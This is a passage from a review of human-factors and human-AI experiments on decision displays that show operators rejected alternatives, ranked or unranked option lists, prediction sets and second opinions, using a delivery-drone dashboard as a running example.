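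In the high-risk cases, pilots looked for a better airport about three-quarters of the time, but the planner never scored another airport higher than the one it recommended. Showing the runner-up, with a line such as "next best: 45%" beside a recommendation of 55%, might also have saved them the search. In interviews, pilots most often asked for fewer menus between them and the information they needed.

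The study cannot show whether the pilots made better decisions. They followed the recommendation in 73–95% of cases, depending on the risk and the version of the display, and agreed less often when the risk was high. The statistical test found no significant effect of transparency on agreement, although the paper's summary describes agreement as increasing with transparency. Agreement is also hard to interpret because the study included no planted errors. A pilot who chose a different airport because the airline had mechanics there would count as disagreeing with the planner, although that might be a good reason.

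### A full list of options

Luo, Du and Yang come closest to testing a display of rejected alternatives. In their game, a hunter explores a grid of 16 squares to find a gold bar while avoiding pits and a monster called the wumpus. The player gains 500 points for finding the gold, loses 100 for a pit, and loses 1,000 for meeting the wumpus, which also ends the game. Sensors warn of dangers in neighbouring squares, and an assistant uses these warnings to recommend the next move.

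Players always saw a red star on the recommended square. The display added every square they could move to next, grouped by risk and ranked by expected score. For each group, it showed the chance of finding gold, falling into a pit, meeting the wumpus or finding nothing. Each participant played five maps with the display and five without. The analysis covers 28 of the 34 participants, after exclusions for equipment faults and two outlying scores.

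Players' trust rose over the five maps with the display and stayed roughly level without it. By the last map, they rated their trust at about 8 out of 9 with the display and 6.8 without. They also accepted more of the recommendations with the display, though they accepted nearly all of them even without it. Luo and colleagues report no significant effect on the players' scores, but the statistics printed next to that statement would indicate a significant effect. They are identical to the statistics for acceptance, so they are probably a copying error.

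Luo and colleagues interpret the higher trust as better calibrated, meaning closer to what the assistant deserved, because it earned about 91% of the points available to a player who could see the whole map. But the experiment had no weak assistant for comparison. If the display raised trust in a weak assistant just as much, it would be persuasive without being informative. A fair test would include both a strong and a weak assistant and check whether the display raises trust in the strong one and lowers it in the weak one.

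The odds on the display are also questionable. The assistant gives any square it has identified as safe a 50% chance of containing the gold, but the map has only one gold bar, so the chances for three safe squares would add up to 150%. The ranking still worked well because the assistant only needed to put safe squares ahead of dangerous ones. The display accurately showed what the assistant computed, and players came to trust the assistant more while reading figures that could not be right. A drone dashboard could have the same fault. An agent might rank A, B and D sensibly while overstating the risk of all three, which would mislead an operator who used those figures to decide about irreplaceable cargo.

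An earlier experiment that Luo and colleagues describe suggests that the choice of reliability figure matters too. Du, Huang and Yang had 60 people use an imperfect threat detector and told them about its reliability in different ways. People relied on it more appropriately when they knew how often its alerts were correct, or how often it was right overall. Knowing what share of real threats it detected and what share of harmless cases it correctly passed helped less. An operator looking at a recommendation wants to know how likely it is to be right, and these last two figures do not show that directly.

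### Higher trust did not always mean better decisions

In three of the studies, people trusted the agent more when they knew more about its choice, but the first convoy experiment was the exception. Participants who saw reasons alone made the best decisions but gave RoboLeader the lowest trust ratings, 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84. Those who saw only the recommendation gave it 58.6, and those who saw both the reasons and the age of the information gave it 61.6. Only the difference between 54.4 and 61.6 was significant.

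RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, so lower trust was reasonable. Of the three convoy displays, users trusted the one with timestamps most, but they accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions with it as with the display that gave reasons alone. A company that chose a display by asking users which system they trusted most would have picked the one with timestamps.

### Workload, awareness and reading time

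None of these studies found that explanations significantly increased overall workload, but small experiments can miss moderate effects. In the second convoy experiment, the average workload was 67.0 out of 100 without reasons and 62.8 with them. Given how much individual ratings varied, the results are compatible with anything from a 12-point fall to a 4-point rise.

Workload ratings can also miss a drop in performance on another task. The convoy participants had to spot threats on the vehicles' cameras while they chose routes. In the second experiment, the group given reasons and timestamps spotted fewer threats than either of the other groups but did not report a higher workload.

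Reasons did not improve participants' situation awareness in either experiment. Wright and colleagues measured it with 18 questions per mission about what was around the participants, why they had made their choices and what would happen next. In the first experiment, the group with timestamps knew the most about its surroundings, but Wright and colleagues suspect it was neglecting the route decisions to watch the cameras. *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (2015), a study of people supervising a single robot in simulated city streets, also found that more information did not improve awareness but did make trust better calibrated.

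The convoy experiments are a poor guide to how much harm extra reading time can do, because the simulation paused from when a participant acknowledged a suggestion until they decided. Showing hazards on both routes added between three and five seconds to each decision, but the extra time had no effect on the convoy.

### Combining the studies

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews five studies that varied how much an agent explained, including Mercado and colleagues' study and work on the convoy.

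| Measure | What the five studies found |
|---|---|
| Performance | generally better with reasons, but sometimes worse when more detail was added |
| Response time | no clear effect |
| Workload | no clear effect |
| Situation awareness | measured in one study, which found a gain from reasons and predicted outcomes, but not once uncertainty was added |
| Trust | rose only with uncertainty information in one study, and with reasons but not uncertainty in another |
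| Usability | rose with reasons and uncertainty in one study, and fell when uncertainty was added in another |

The most consistent result is that people perform better when they see the agent's reasons. Results differ mostly on what else to show, and uncertainty is the clearest example. This may be because the studies showed uncertainty in different forms. Bhaskara concludes that researchers still need to find out which information helps in which situation, and why.

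The five studies also provide less evidence than five independent ones would, because their authors and methods overlap. Jessie Chen, who led the work on the transparency model, is a co-author of most of them. If the shared methods have a weakness, such as the high error rates, combining the results will not remove it.

The pooled benefit also can't be credited to showing rejected alternatives. In the vehicle and convoy studies, every condition showed both options, so comparing the conditions can't measure the effect of showing the second one. The conditions differed in a mixture of reasons, predictions, uncertainty and timestamps, some of which can help without any second option. Luo and colleagues cite an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which 15 flight instructors used a system that helped them deal with ice on the aircraft. The instructors had fewer stalls when the system showed a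 measure of confidence in its recommendation.

### Separating the alternative from its explanation

To measure what a visible alternative adds, an experiment would need to vary the alternative and the reasons separately, which for the drone means four screens. The invented figures below show the share of the agent's wrong choices that operators might catch with each screen.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
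|---|---|---|
| Only route A on screen | 20% | 35% |
| Routes A and B on screen | 30% | 50% |

A study like that of Mercado and colleagues compares the two cells in the bottom row and finds that reasons add 20 points. A study like that of Luo and colleagues compares the top left cell with the bottom right one and finds that the two changes together add 30 points. Neither would reveal that showing B adds 10 points without reasons and 15 with them.

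The top right cell is the hardest to build, because a natural reason for choosing A often mentions B. An operator who reads "six minutes faster than B" learns that B exists even if the map doesn't show it. The researchers would need a reason that concerns A alone, such as "arrives in 20 minutes, with a 4% chance of failure". They would also need to count needless overrides on all four screens, since the convoy results show that a display can help operators catch many more errors without improving the total score.

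## Experiments that change how many options operators see

Researchers have compared displays that show an operator no options, one recommendation, a short list or a full list. Seeing the options usually helped people decide better or faster when the automation was right. When it was wrong, a longer list often didn't protect them from its mistakes, and whether the computer had ranked the options seems to have mattered more than how many it showed.

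### A proposed route or a blank map

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to decide where each of four simulated flights should go after running into bad weather. All the pilots could draw a route on a map, and the computer would fill in the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.

Ten pilots had only this sketching tool. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain, then ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also showed them a route of its own as soon as the case began.

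| Pilots out of 10 | Sketching only | Computer route on request | Computer route shown at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: flew north, the faster way round | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3: chose the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |

The second case shows why an operator might want a computer's proposal. A line of storms blocked the way, and the gap to the south looked easier but had headwinds. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Four pilots who sketched their own routes went south, and three of the sketching pilots had never opened the wind display.

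In the first case, sketching made pilots more cautious. Everyone flew north of the storm, but six of the ten sketching pilots stayed further from it than the computer's route did. Sketching pilots had to choose each leg separately, so they zoomed in on the point where the shorter path turned south and saw how close it came to the forecast storm. Most pilots with a computer route looked at it on the national map and decided it was fine. Layton and colleagues considered both routes reasonable, so this caution had no clear benefit until the third case.

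### Checking the alternative harder than the proposal

The third flight was from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered along much of the way. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain. When told to avoid all turbulence and rain, it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily have merged. A western route was safer, but the computer would suggest it only if the pilot allowed light turbulence and rain.

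Four of the ten pilots who saw the eastern route at the start chose it, compared with one of the ten who sketched. The difference is weak evidence because the groups are so small. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would appear about 30% of the time if the displays made no difference.

Before choosing, nine of the ten pilots who saw the computer's route immediately also worked out a route in another direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them created the western route, found moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end, and rejected it. They then took the eastern route because they had no other plan ready, and showed no sign of having considered what would happen if the forecast for it was wrong. One of these pilots said afterwards that the western route was better.

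These pilots compared two options but tested only one properly. A drone operator could make the same mistake by opening route B, seeing that it takes six minutes longer, and going back to A without considering A's higher risk of failure. A dashboard can make this less likely by showing the main weakness of each route in the same place, including the route the agent chose.

Having pilots sketch their own routes did not always prevent poor choices. One pilot picked each waypoint in turn by looking at nearby storms, and arrived at the eastern route without any suggestion from the computer. Another flew all the way round the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

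The fourth case had no single right answer. A route north of an isolated storm near Dallas saved about three minutes and 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting north. Ten of the 30 pilots went south to keep clear of it. Seven of the ten pilots who immediately saw the computer's northern route chose to go north, compared with five in each of the other groups. This difference could easily be due to chance. The choice depended on how much delay the pilot would accept for extra safety, just as the drone decision depended on the value given to a point of failure risk.

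*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment that the researchers later ran with 27 airline dispatchers. According to Hayes, Larson and Ravinder in *Weasel*, the researchers reported in a 1997 paper that the computer's flawed routes seemed to have less influence on people who had explored the problem before seeing them.

### One recommendation, a short list or a full list

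The flight-planning study compared having a proposal with having none, while Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared proposals of different lengths. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes their experiment. Participants watched a simulated battlefield, identified the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to engage it. An automated aid helped them in one of four ways, and its advice was correct either 80% or 60% of the time.

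| What the aid displayed | Accuracy when the aid was right | Accuracy when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| possible pairings of units, unranked, with facts such as distances | smallest gain | no significant loss |
| all possible pairings, ranked | larger gain | sharp fall |
| the top three pairings | larger again | sharp fall |
| the single best pairing | largest gain | sharp fall |

When the aid was right, people were more accurate with fewer options. They also decided faster with the three displays that included a ranking or recommendation. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three of those displays, but not with the unranked list.

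The result for the full ranked list is the most important one for dashboards that show rejected alternatives. The list included every possible pairing, so people who chose wrongly had the correct answer on their screens. It was ranked too low, and many people did not go far enough down the list to find it or did not recognise it when they did. A drone dashboard that lists A, B and D by score could fail in the same way if the agent's rate for risk is wrong.

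Unlike the other lists, the unranked list had no ranking and gave people the facts they needed to rank the options themselves. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that both differences helped, because people kept working out the value of each option for themselves and could still see the underlying information. The experiment can't separate the two effects. A ranked list with the same facts beside each pairing might do better than the ranked lists in this study, and such a list would be closer to the comparison table for the drone.

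An earlier experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990) supports the same conclusion. Participants identified aircraft for an air-defence system with help from imperfect automation. The automation's mistakes hurt their performance more when it recommended an identification than when it only reported the target's status.

In the 2007 experiment, wrong advice also did more harm when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute this to overreliance, since people who seldom see an error have less reason to look for one. This suggests that operators would be slowest to question a good agent, which may be wrong only a few times in a hundred.

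### When every option on the list has the same gap

A list can also mislead by leaving something out. Weasel is a program that helps military analysts consider what an enemy might do. It generates every arrangement of enemy units that fits the analyst's assumptions and a set of built-in rules, but doesn't choose between the arrangements. Hayes and colleagues tested it with 18 people from the US Army and Air Force, 13 with intermediate experience and five experts.

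Each participant worked on three scenarios, for which Weasel offered eight, two and four arrangements. Two evaluators scored each person's set of enemy plans from 1 to 10. Average quality rose when participants used Weasel (p = 0.018). The gain came mostly from the intermediates, whose scores moved close to the experts'. The experts' scores did not change significantly.

In the third scenario, the list of four left out every plan in which the enemy defended all the approaches. Average quality still did not fall, but some participants repeated the omission. Hayes and colleagues give the number of these participants as three in one sentence and five in another, and say that three were experts. Only one person made the same omission when working by hand.

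Hayes and colleagues conclude that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky route, such as the one in the flight-planning study. The comparison is loose because the tasks and scoring were so different. With an incomplete list, an analyst can still check all four arrangements, find nothing wrong with any of them, and miss the most important plan.

The study also tested whether people resist a flawed list if they work on the problem first. In two of the three procedures, participants wrote their own plans before seeing Weasel's. Four of the five people who repeated the omission had written their own plans first. Since twice as many procedures began this way, a split of four to one is close to what chance would produce. The result doesn't support the idea that thinking first protects people, but the numbers are too small to rule it out.

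For the drone, the equivalent would be a planner that considers only direct flights. It could list ten routes without including one through the relay station. With a line such as "searched: direct flights only", the operator would at least know where to look for missing options. Users can read Weasel's fixed rules, and every participant had a printed copy, but some still repeated the omission.

### Naming the second possibility

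Showing operators an unlikely alternative can change their decision. In an experiment published in 1998, Simon Banbury and colleagues asked pilots whether they would shoot at an aircraft that an automated system had identified with a stated level of confidence. Some displays also showed the second possible identity. Pilots were less willing to shoot when they were shown that this second possibility was a friendly aircraft.

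The confidence figure alone doesn't show the pilot what else the target could be. Suppose the system is 90% sure that a target is a particular enemy fighter. If the remaining 10% is another type of enemy fighter, a mistake may hardly matter, but if it is a friendly aircraft, a pilot who fires has a 1-in-10 chance of killing an ally. A careful pilot would treat these cases very differently, yet the display could read "90% confident" in both.

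This supports showing one well-chosen alternative, in this case about what might be true rather than what to do. The same applies to route A's 4% chance of failure. An operator may accept that risk if failure means the drone turns back with the supplies, but not if it means a crash near a school. A dashboard that shows what failure would probably involve gives the operator a reason to open route B that the percentage alone does not.

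As with the hazards on both convoy routes, the extra caution may not improve decisions, because a pilot who holds fire whenever a target might be friendly will also spare some enemies.

### Showing the outcome of every option

The option-awareness researchers have the strongest result in favour of showing operators every option. Medical Xpress' *Emergency response could be faster, better, and more confident* describes one of four studies that Pfaff, Klein, Drury and colleagues published together in 2013. Participants read about 40 simulated emergencies, such as fires, riots and burglaries, and decided how many police vehicles or fire trucks to send to each. One group saw only a description of each emergency, while the other also saw how each possible number of vehicles would affect the likely outcomes.

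| | Description only | Description and outcomes for each option |
|---|---|---|
| Correct number of vehicles | 42% | 67% |
| Decision speed | about the same | about the same |
| Confidence | lower | much higher |

The second group, which saw forecast outcomes, chose correctly in about ten more of the 40 emergencies than the first. People without the forecasts tended to send too few vehicles. The extra information did not slow the second group down, perhaps because reading a forecast took no longer than imagining one. Drury and colleagues say that forecasts also sped up decisions in their earlier experiments, so the effect on speed seems to vary with the task.

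Both groups could send the same numbers of vehicles, so the display made the options easier to compare without adding new ones. It also left the choice to the participant, much as the unranked list did in the battlefield experiment. For the drone, an equivalent display would chart likely arrival times and failures for routes A, B and D without marking one as chosen.

The gain depends on accurate forecasts, and a faulty chart might make responders more confident in a mistake. Pilots in the flight-planning study faced a similar problem, because the computer's route was sensible only if the forecast was correct. An experiment with deliberately faulty forecasts would show whether people can still use their own knowledge when a chart contradicts it.

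### Several plans or one plan in a helicopter

*Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications* (Roth and Schulte, 2022) compared a set of alternatives with a single proposal in a helicopter simulator. Ten military pilots each supervised three drones while other units asked to borrow them. For every request, the pilot had to decide which drone to lend and when, without spoiling their own mission.

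Each pilot flew six missions of 10 to 15 minutes, two in each of three conditions. In the first, they planned by hand. In the second, a planning agent offered various workable plans without rating them. In the third, the agent proposed the plan it rated best, and the pilot could accept it or change the drone and timing. Once per mission, the simulation froze and the pilot marked where they thought the three drones were, with an area around each guess to show how unsure they were.

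| Average | By hand | Unrated alternatives | One proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 25.2 s | 17.9 s | 16.7 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 6 | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Error in the marked positions | 1.91 | 1.86 | 2.39 |
| Area of uncertainty | 2.48 | 1.97 | 3.23 |

Pilots answered requests faster when the agent proposed either one plan or a set of alternatives, but with one plan they had a worse idea of where their drones were. Compared with the set of alternatives, the single proposal saved 1.3 seconds per request and increased the position error by 28%. Roth and Schulte think pilots who choose between plans remember the plan and their reasons for it, while those who approve a proposal don't have to work these out.

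The evidence is thin. Roth and Schulte first describe the results as non-significant trends but later call some of the differences significant. The study measured performance as response time, so it does not show whether pilots made better plans. None of the proposals was deliberately wrong, so it also does not show whether pilots with a clearer picture would have caught more errors.

The alternatives also made more work for pilots, who often switched back and forth between plans and had to reread the redrawn map each time. A display that drew two or three plans together would avoid some of this effort.

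Endsley and Kaber found a larger drawback in the control-task experiment with thirty people, published in 1999. Performance was significantly worse when people and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone, possibly because people had to think up their own options, read the computer's, and then decide between the two. A dashboard of rejected alternatives requires less work because the operator doesn't have to think up any options, but a tool that prompts operators to add routes during a busy flight could cause the same problem.

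In that experiment, people did best when the computer carried out the actions, as long as it was working. After it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves were worse at recovering. A list of options would not solve this, because an operator can follow every choice on a screen and still be out of practice at flying the drone.

### One option of each kind

Layton and colleagues had nearly the same idea for a short list as Roth and Schulte, almost thirty years apart. Both thought the computer should group the options by kind and show the best of each. For routing around a storm, that means the best route to the north and the best to the south. For the helicopter pilots, it meant the best plan for each of the three drones.

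Roth and Schulte give a good reason to show alternatives that differ from the rejected proposal. Someone who rejects a proposal probably dislikes something about it, and a near-copy is likely to have the same fault. Layton and colleagues hoped that showing pilots two different routes would make them ask which was better if the forecast was wrong. They also warned that pilots might focus only on the routes shown and miss a better option, as some users of Weasel later did.

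Neither team tested the idea. Layton and colleagues proposed it after their experiment, and Roth and Schulte didn't have time to include it in theirs. The closest design with results is the battlefield study's top-three display, but it listed the three highest-scoring options, which may have been similar to one another. Later experiments with language-model agents compare three paths with nine, so they are more relevant to the length of a list than to its variety.

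### Do longer lists keep people evaluating?

A list may help because it keeps the operator evaluating options. Not every list seems to do this, since in the battlefield experiment people with a full ranked list did badly when the aid was wrong, as did people with a single recommendation. The explanation fits the unranked list much better, because people had to judge the options to use it. It also fits the helicopter pilots' clearer memory of where their drones were.

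But evaluation alone isn't enough. The pilots who saw the eastern route right away explored more directions than anyone else in that case, and four of them still chose it. They needed to ask whether the forecast was reliable, and looking at more routes did not prompt them to do so.

The emergency study is evidence against the opposing explanation that a list only adds reading time, because people who saw every option's outcomes were far more accurate and no slower. In the helicopter study, using a set of alternatives took barely a second longer than using a single proposal and was much faster than planning by hand. The extra reading there mainly raised workload ratings.

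The results fit a narrower explanation better than either of these. A list helps when the operator has to do some of the comparing and has the facts to do so. If the agent has already ranked the options, many people accept its ranking. For the drone, this favours showing each route's minutes and risk more prominently than its total score, because the score already includes the agent's judgement about how much each minute should count.

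### Choosing a display for an agent that is sometimes wrong

No display was best in every condition of the battlefield experiment, so a break-even calculation like the one for the drone display applies here too. Suppose operators choose correctly at these invented rates:

| | Single recommendation | Unranked list with facts |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent is right | 95% | 80% |
| When the agent is wrong | 30% | 75% |
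| Overall, agent right 80% of the time | 82% | 79% |
| Overall, agent right 60% of the time | 69% | 78% |

The recommendation produces fewer errors than the list when the agent is right more than 75% of the time. This threshold shifts if some errors do more harm than others, as in the earlier calculation. If the agent is right 80% of the time, 100 decisions produce 18 errors with the recommendation, 14 of them from following bad advice. The list produces 21 errors, but only five occur when the agent is wrong. If errors made when the agent is wrong do twice as much harm as the others, the weighted totals are 32 for the recommendation and 26 for the list, so the list is the better display.

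### What changes when time is short

The flight-planning, Weasel and helicopter experiments did not compare hurried and unhurried decisions, so we can only infer the effect of time pressure. It should hurt most when operators have to find options themselves. In the third flight-planning case, two pilots who sketched routes each made six attempts before choosing one. The helicopter pilots took about seven seconds longer to answer a request by hand than with a set of alternatives.

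Time pressure also changes how operators use a list. Suppose a drone operator needs five seconds to judge a route and has six seconds to decide. With a ranked list of A, B and D, they'll read the top line and accept it if it looks acceptable, so the list works as a single recommendation. With an unranked list, they'll judge whichever route they happen to read first, and if they take it, they have a one-in-three chance of picking the best. If the agent's first choice is right 80% of the time, the ranked list is far safer.

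With 20 seconds, the operator has time to judge and compare all three routes, so the unranked list could help them catch a bad choice by the agent. A dashboard could therefore show the facts for all three routes without a ranking before take-off, and show only the agent's choice and its switching point when the operator has only a few seconds to decide. This would need testing, because an operator used to one layout may be slow to read the other when they need to decide quickly.

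## Experiments on AI advice that includes the second-best answer

Much of the research on second-best answers uses simpler tasks than flying or mission planning. A person, usually an online worker, answers a question with help from one AI adviser and then moves on to an unrelated question. Most of the questions have a known answer, so researchers can separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In the newest experiments, extra candidate answers helped mainly on questions the AI had answered correctly.

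### Showing two or three candidate answers

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from a model, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence so that raters wouldn't simply pick its top answer. Earlier that year, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a model's two most likely answers on 122 questions where the model was unsure. The two teams share several members.

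| Accuracy | Three candidates (Shi and colleagues) | Two candidates (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: people alone | about 76% | 43.5% |
| AI right: people with candidates | about 84% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong: people alone | 36.7% | 19.3% |
| AI wrong: people with candidates | 20.6% | 24.6% |
| All questions: people alone | 62.5% | 28.4% |
| All questions: people with candidates | 61.7% | 38.3% |
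| All questions: AI alone | 65.3% | 37.7% |

In the larger study, raters who saw candidates corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. On detailed plans that were unsafe, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. The loss matters because people working alone knew many things the AI did not. Someone who always knew whether to believe the raters or the AI would have scored 78.0%.

Xu and colleagues' participants outscored the AI by less than one question out of 122, and their gain on questions the AI got wrong could be due to chance. They also had few right answers to lose on those questions, which may be why the study found no drop like the one in the larger experiment.

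Xu and colleagues noticed that people fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. The order of the list can't be the whole explanation, because Shi and colleagues shuffled theirs and found a similar pattern. When the model's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection test and 16% on a test of emotional understanding. Picking at random from three would have given 33%. The reasons for the wrong answer may have been more convincing, or the raters may have been prone to the same mistake as the model.

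The candidates may not account for all of the difference. Shi and colleagues describe the comparison as observational, not as proof of cause. The model that wrote the candidates also couldn't search the web, whereas the AI in the comparison could for two sets of factual questions. When people saw candidates, their accuracy fell by 26.3 points on one of those sets but rose by more than 30 points on a test about bias and fairness.

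### Explaining both answers

An adviser can also recommend one answer and give the case for another. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from the US law-school entrance exam. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation of that answer, and others saw explanations of its top two answers.

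On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. For beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%, but people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve on this, and explaining two answers was not significantly better or worse than explaining one.

The averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. Explaining the AI's answer generally made people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the explanation made them less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions, but more accurate on book reviews. In a pilot study, explaining the second-best answer as well made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it also reduced the benefit when the advice was right.

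Bansal and colleagues therefore tried explaining the second answer only when the AI's confidence was below its median. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Doubting an answer is not enough if the person can't work out the right one. A review could only be positive or negative, so people already knew the other option and needed evidence to decide between the two.

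### How to build a prediction set

A prediction set, as in the earlier skin-photograph example, shows a second answer only when its score reaches a cut-off. A smaller example shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose the delivery drone's classifier labels photographs of the landing pad "clear", "person" or "vehicle", and the developers want sets that contain the right label at least 80% of the time. In nine test photographs, the classifier gave the right label these scores:

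0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.62, 0.47, 0.30, 0.12

They multiply 80% by one more than the number of photographs, which gives 0.8 × 10 = 8. The eighth score, 0.30, is the cut-off, so the set includes every label that scores at least 0.30.

| New photograph | Clear | Person | Vehicle | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | clear |
| Dusk | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 | clear, person |

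The method works because the score of the right label for a new photograph of the same kind is equally likely to take any of ten positions in the ranking. It can fall above all nine existing scores, between two adjacent ones, or below all nine. In eight of the ten positions, it is at or above the cut-off.

The 80% is an average over every group of nine photographs the developers might have used. For any one group, there is about a 20% chance that the prediction sets will contain the right label less than 70% of the time. With 99 photographs, that chance falls to about 1%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that a guarantee valid for any number of test cases may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few.

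The guarantee also doesn't determine what the operator should do. At dusk, the set includes both a clear pad and a pad with a person on it. Without the scores, the operator can't tell which is more likely, and even with them must decide how much risk to accept in landing. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues more generally that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is not fully defined.

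### Trials of prediction sets

The newest trial applied the idea to actions. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought a wildfire on a grid of 100 tiles, one tile at a time. An AI agent scored every burning tile from 0 to 1. Players could choose only tiles that scored close to the best one, and the rest appeared faded. With a margin of 0.1, for example, a player could choose tiles scoring 1.00 and 0.93 but not one scoring 0.70. (The software also added a small random boost to every score except the best.)

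With the best margin, players did about 30% better than people without help and 2.3% better than the agent alone. Those figures measure how much of the forest caught fire, so they don't separate the turns where the agent's top-ranked move was right from those where it was wrong. The best margin also came from comparing many, so the small advantage over the agent might shrink in a new trial.

Players could not overrule the agent by choosing a faded tile. An earlier experiment, reported in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), tested whether letting people overrule the AI helps. In it, 2,751 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. One version of the display made people choose from the labels the classifier suggested (the prediction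 set), while the other also let them answer "other" and pick any label.

People did better when they had to choose from the set. Those who could choose other answers seldom found the right one when the set omitted it, and they more often missed it when the set included it. Straitouri and colleagues later described such forced-choice systems as more accurate than either the person or the classifier alone.

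A forced choice guarantees an error whenever the right label is missing from the set. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, studied cases in which people would have been right alone but could not be right with the system. They found that designers can limit how often this happens, but average accuracy falls somewhat. A drone operator who knows that a closure has ended needs a way to choose route C, so forced choice is better suited to labeling a photograph than to routing a flight when the operator has information the agent lacks.

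In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 450 people to get no help, three suggested labels every time, or a prediction set whose size varied. Everyone was free to choose any label. The tasks were to identify objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, and types of name in sentences. On all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with sets of varying size than with three labels. For emotions, average accuracy was 59.1% with the varying sets and 55.4% with three labels.

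This is good evidence against always showing the same number of alternatives, but weaker evidence for showing alternatives at all. The varying sets helped most when they contained a single label, which indicated that the model rated no other label as a serious rival. People working with the model also did not reliably beat the model alone. The model's first answer was more accurate than any group of people on the emotions and the names, but less accurate than even unaided people on the objects.

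Prediction sets can also help some groups of people more than others. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tried to make sets fairer by having them contain the right answer equally often for every group. This increased the differences in outcomes between groups, perhaps because groups for which the model was less accurate then got larger sets. The differences were smaller when the sets were the same size for every group.

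### Contrasting the advice with the person's likely answer

People often ask why an adviser chose one option over another, so a display could compare the advice with the answer the person was about to give. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) tested software that predicts this answer and explains how the AI's choice differs from it. Other versions used a random alternative or asked people for their answer first. Another group read only an ordinary explanation of the AI's choice.

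People who read explanations contrasting the AI's answer with the one they were predicted to give improved more at making such decisions without help than people who read ordinary explanations, and their assisted decisions were no less accurate. This benefit is separate from catching an AI error on the spot. People learn something useful from such a contrast only if the AI is right. The same display gives them reasons to abandon a correct answer when the AI is wrong.

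A drone dashboard could use an operator's past choices to predict which route they would pick. The predicted choice may be route C even though the AI ranks route B second.

### A second opinion

A runner-up comes from the same agent as the recommendation and always differs from it, whereas a second opinion comes from another person or model and may match it. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three randomised experiments on second opinions. When people always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation, they followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. It made no difference whether the opinion came from a person or another AI.

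Disagreement between advisers can mislead. Suppose the main adviser is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, the second is right on 70%, and their errors are independent.

| | Share of questions | Main adviser right |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 62% | 90% |
| They disagree | 38% | 63% |

When the two advisers disagree, there is good reason to look more closely, but the main adviser is still more likely to be right. Someone who switches every time they disagree will spoil more right answers than they correct wrong ones. A second-best answer is an even weaker warning sign, because every decision has one, even when it scores far below the top answer.

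Lu and colleagues found that when people could decide when to ask a peer for a second opinion, overreliance fell in some cases without a matching rise in underreliance. This supports putting a second opinion behind a button. It doesn't settle where to put the runner-up, because people may not ask for it when the recommendation has a high score, as the airport study found.

### Evidence for each option, without a recommendation

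*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two ways to reduce overreliance: getting people to consider the evidence themselves, and helping them understand how reliable the system is. In support of the first, Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they got search results and evidence without the model's verdict.

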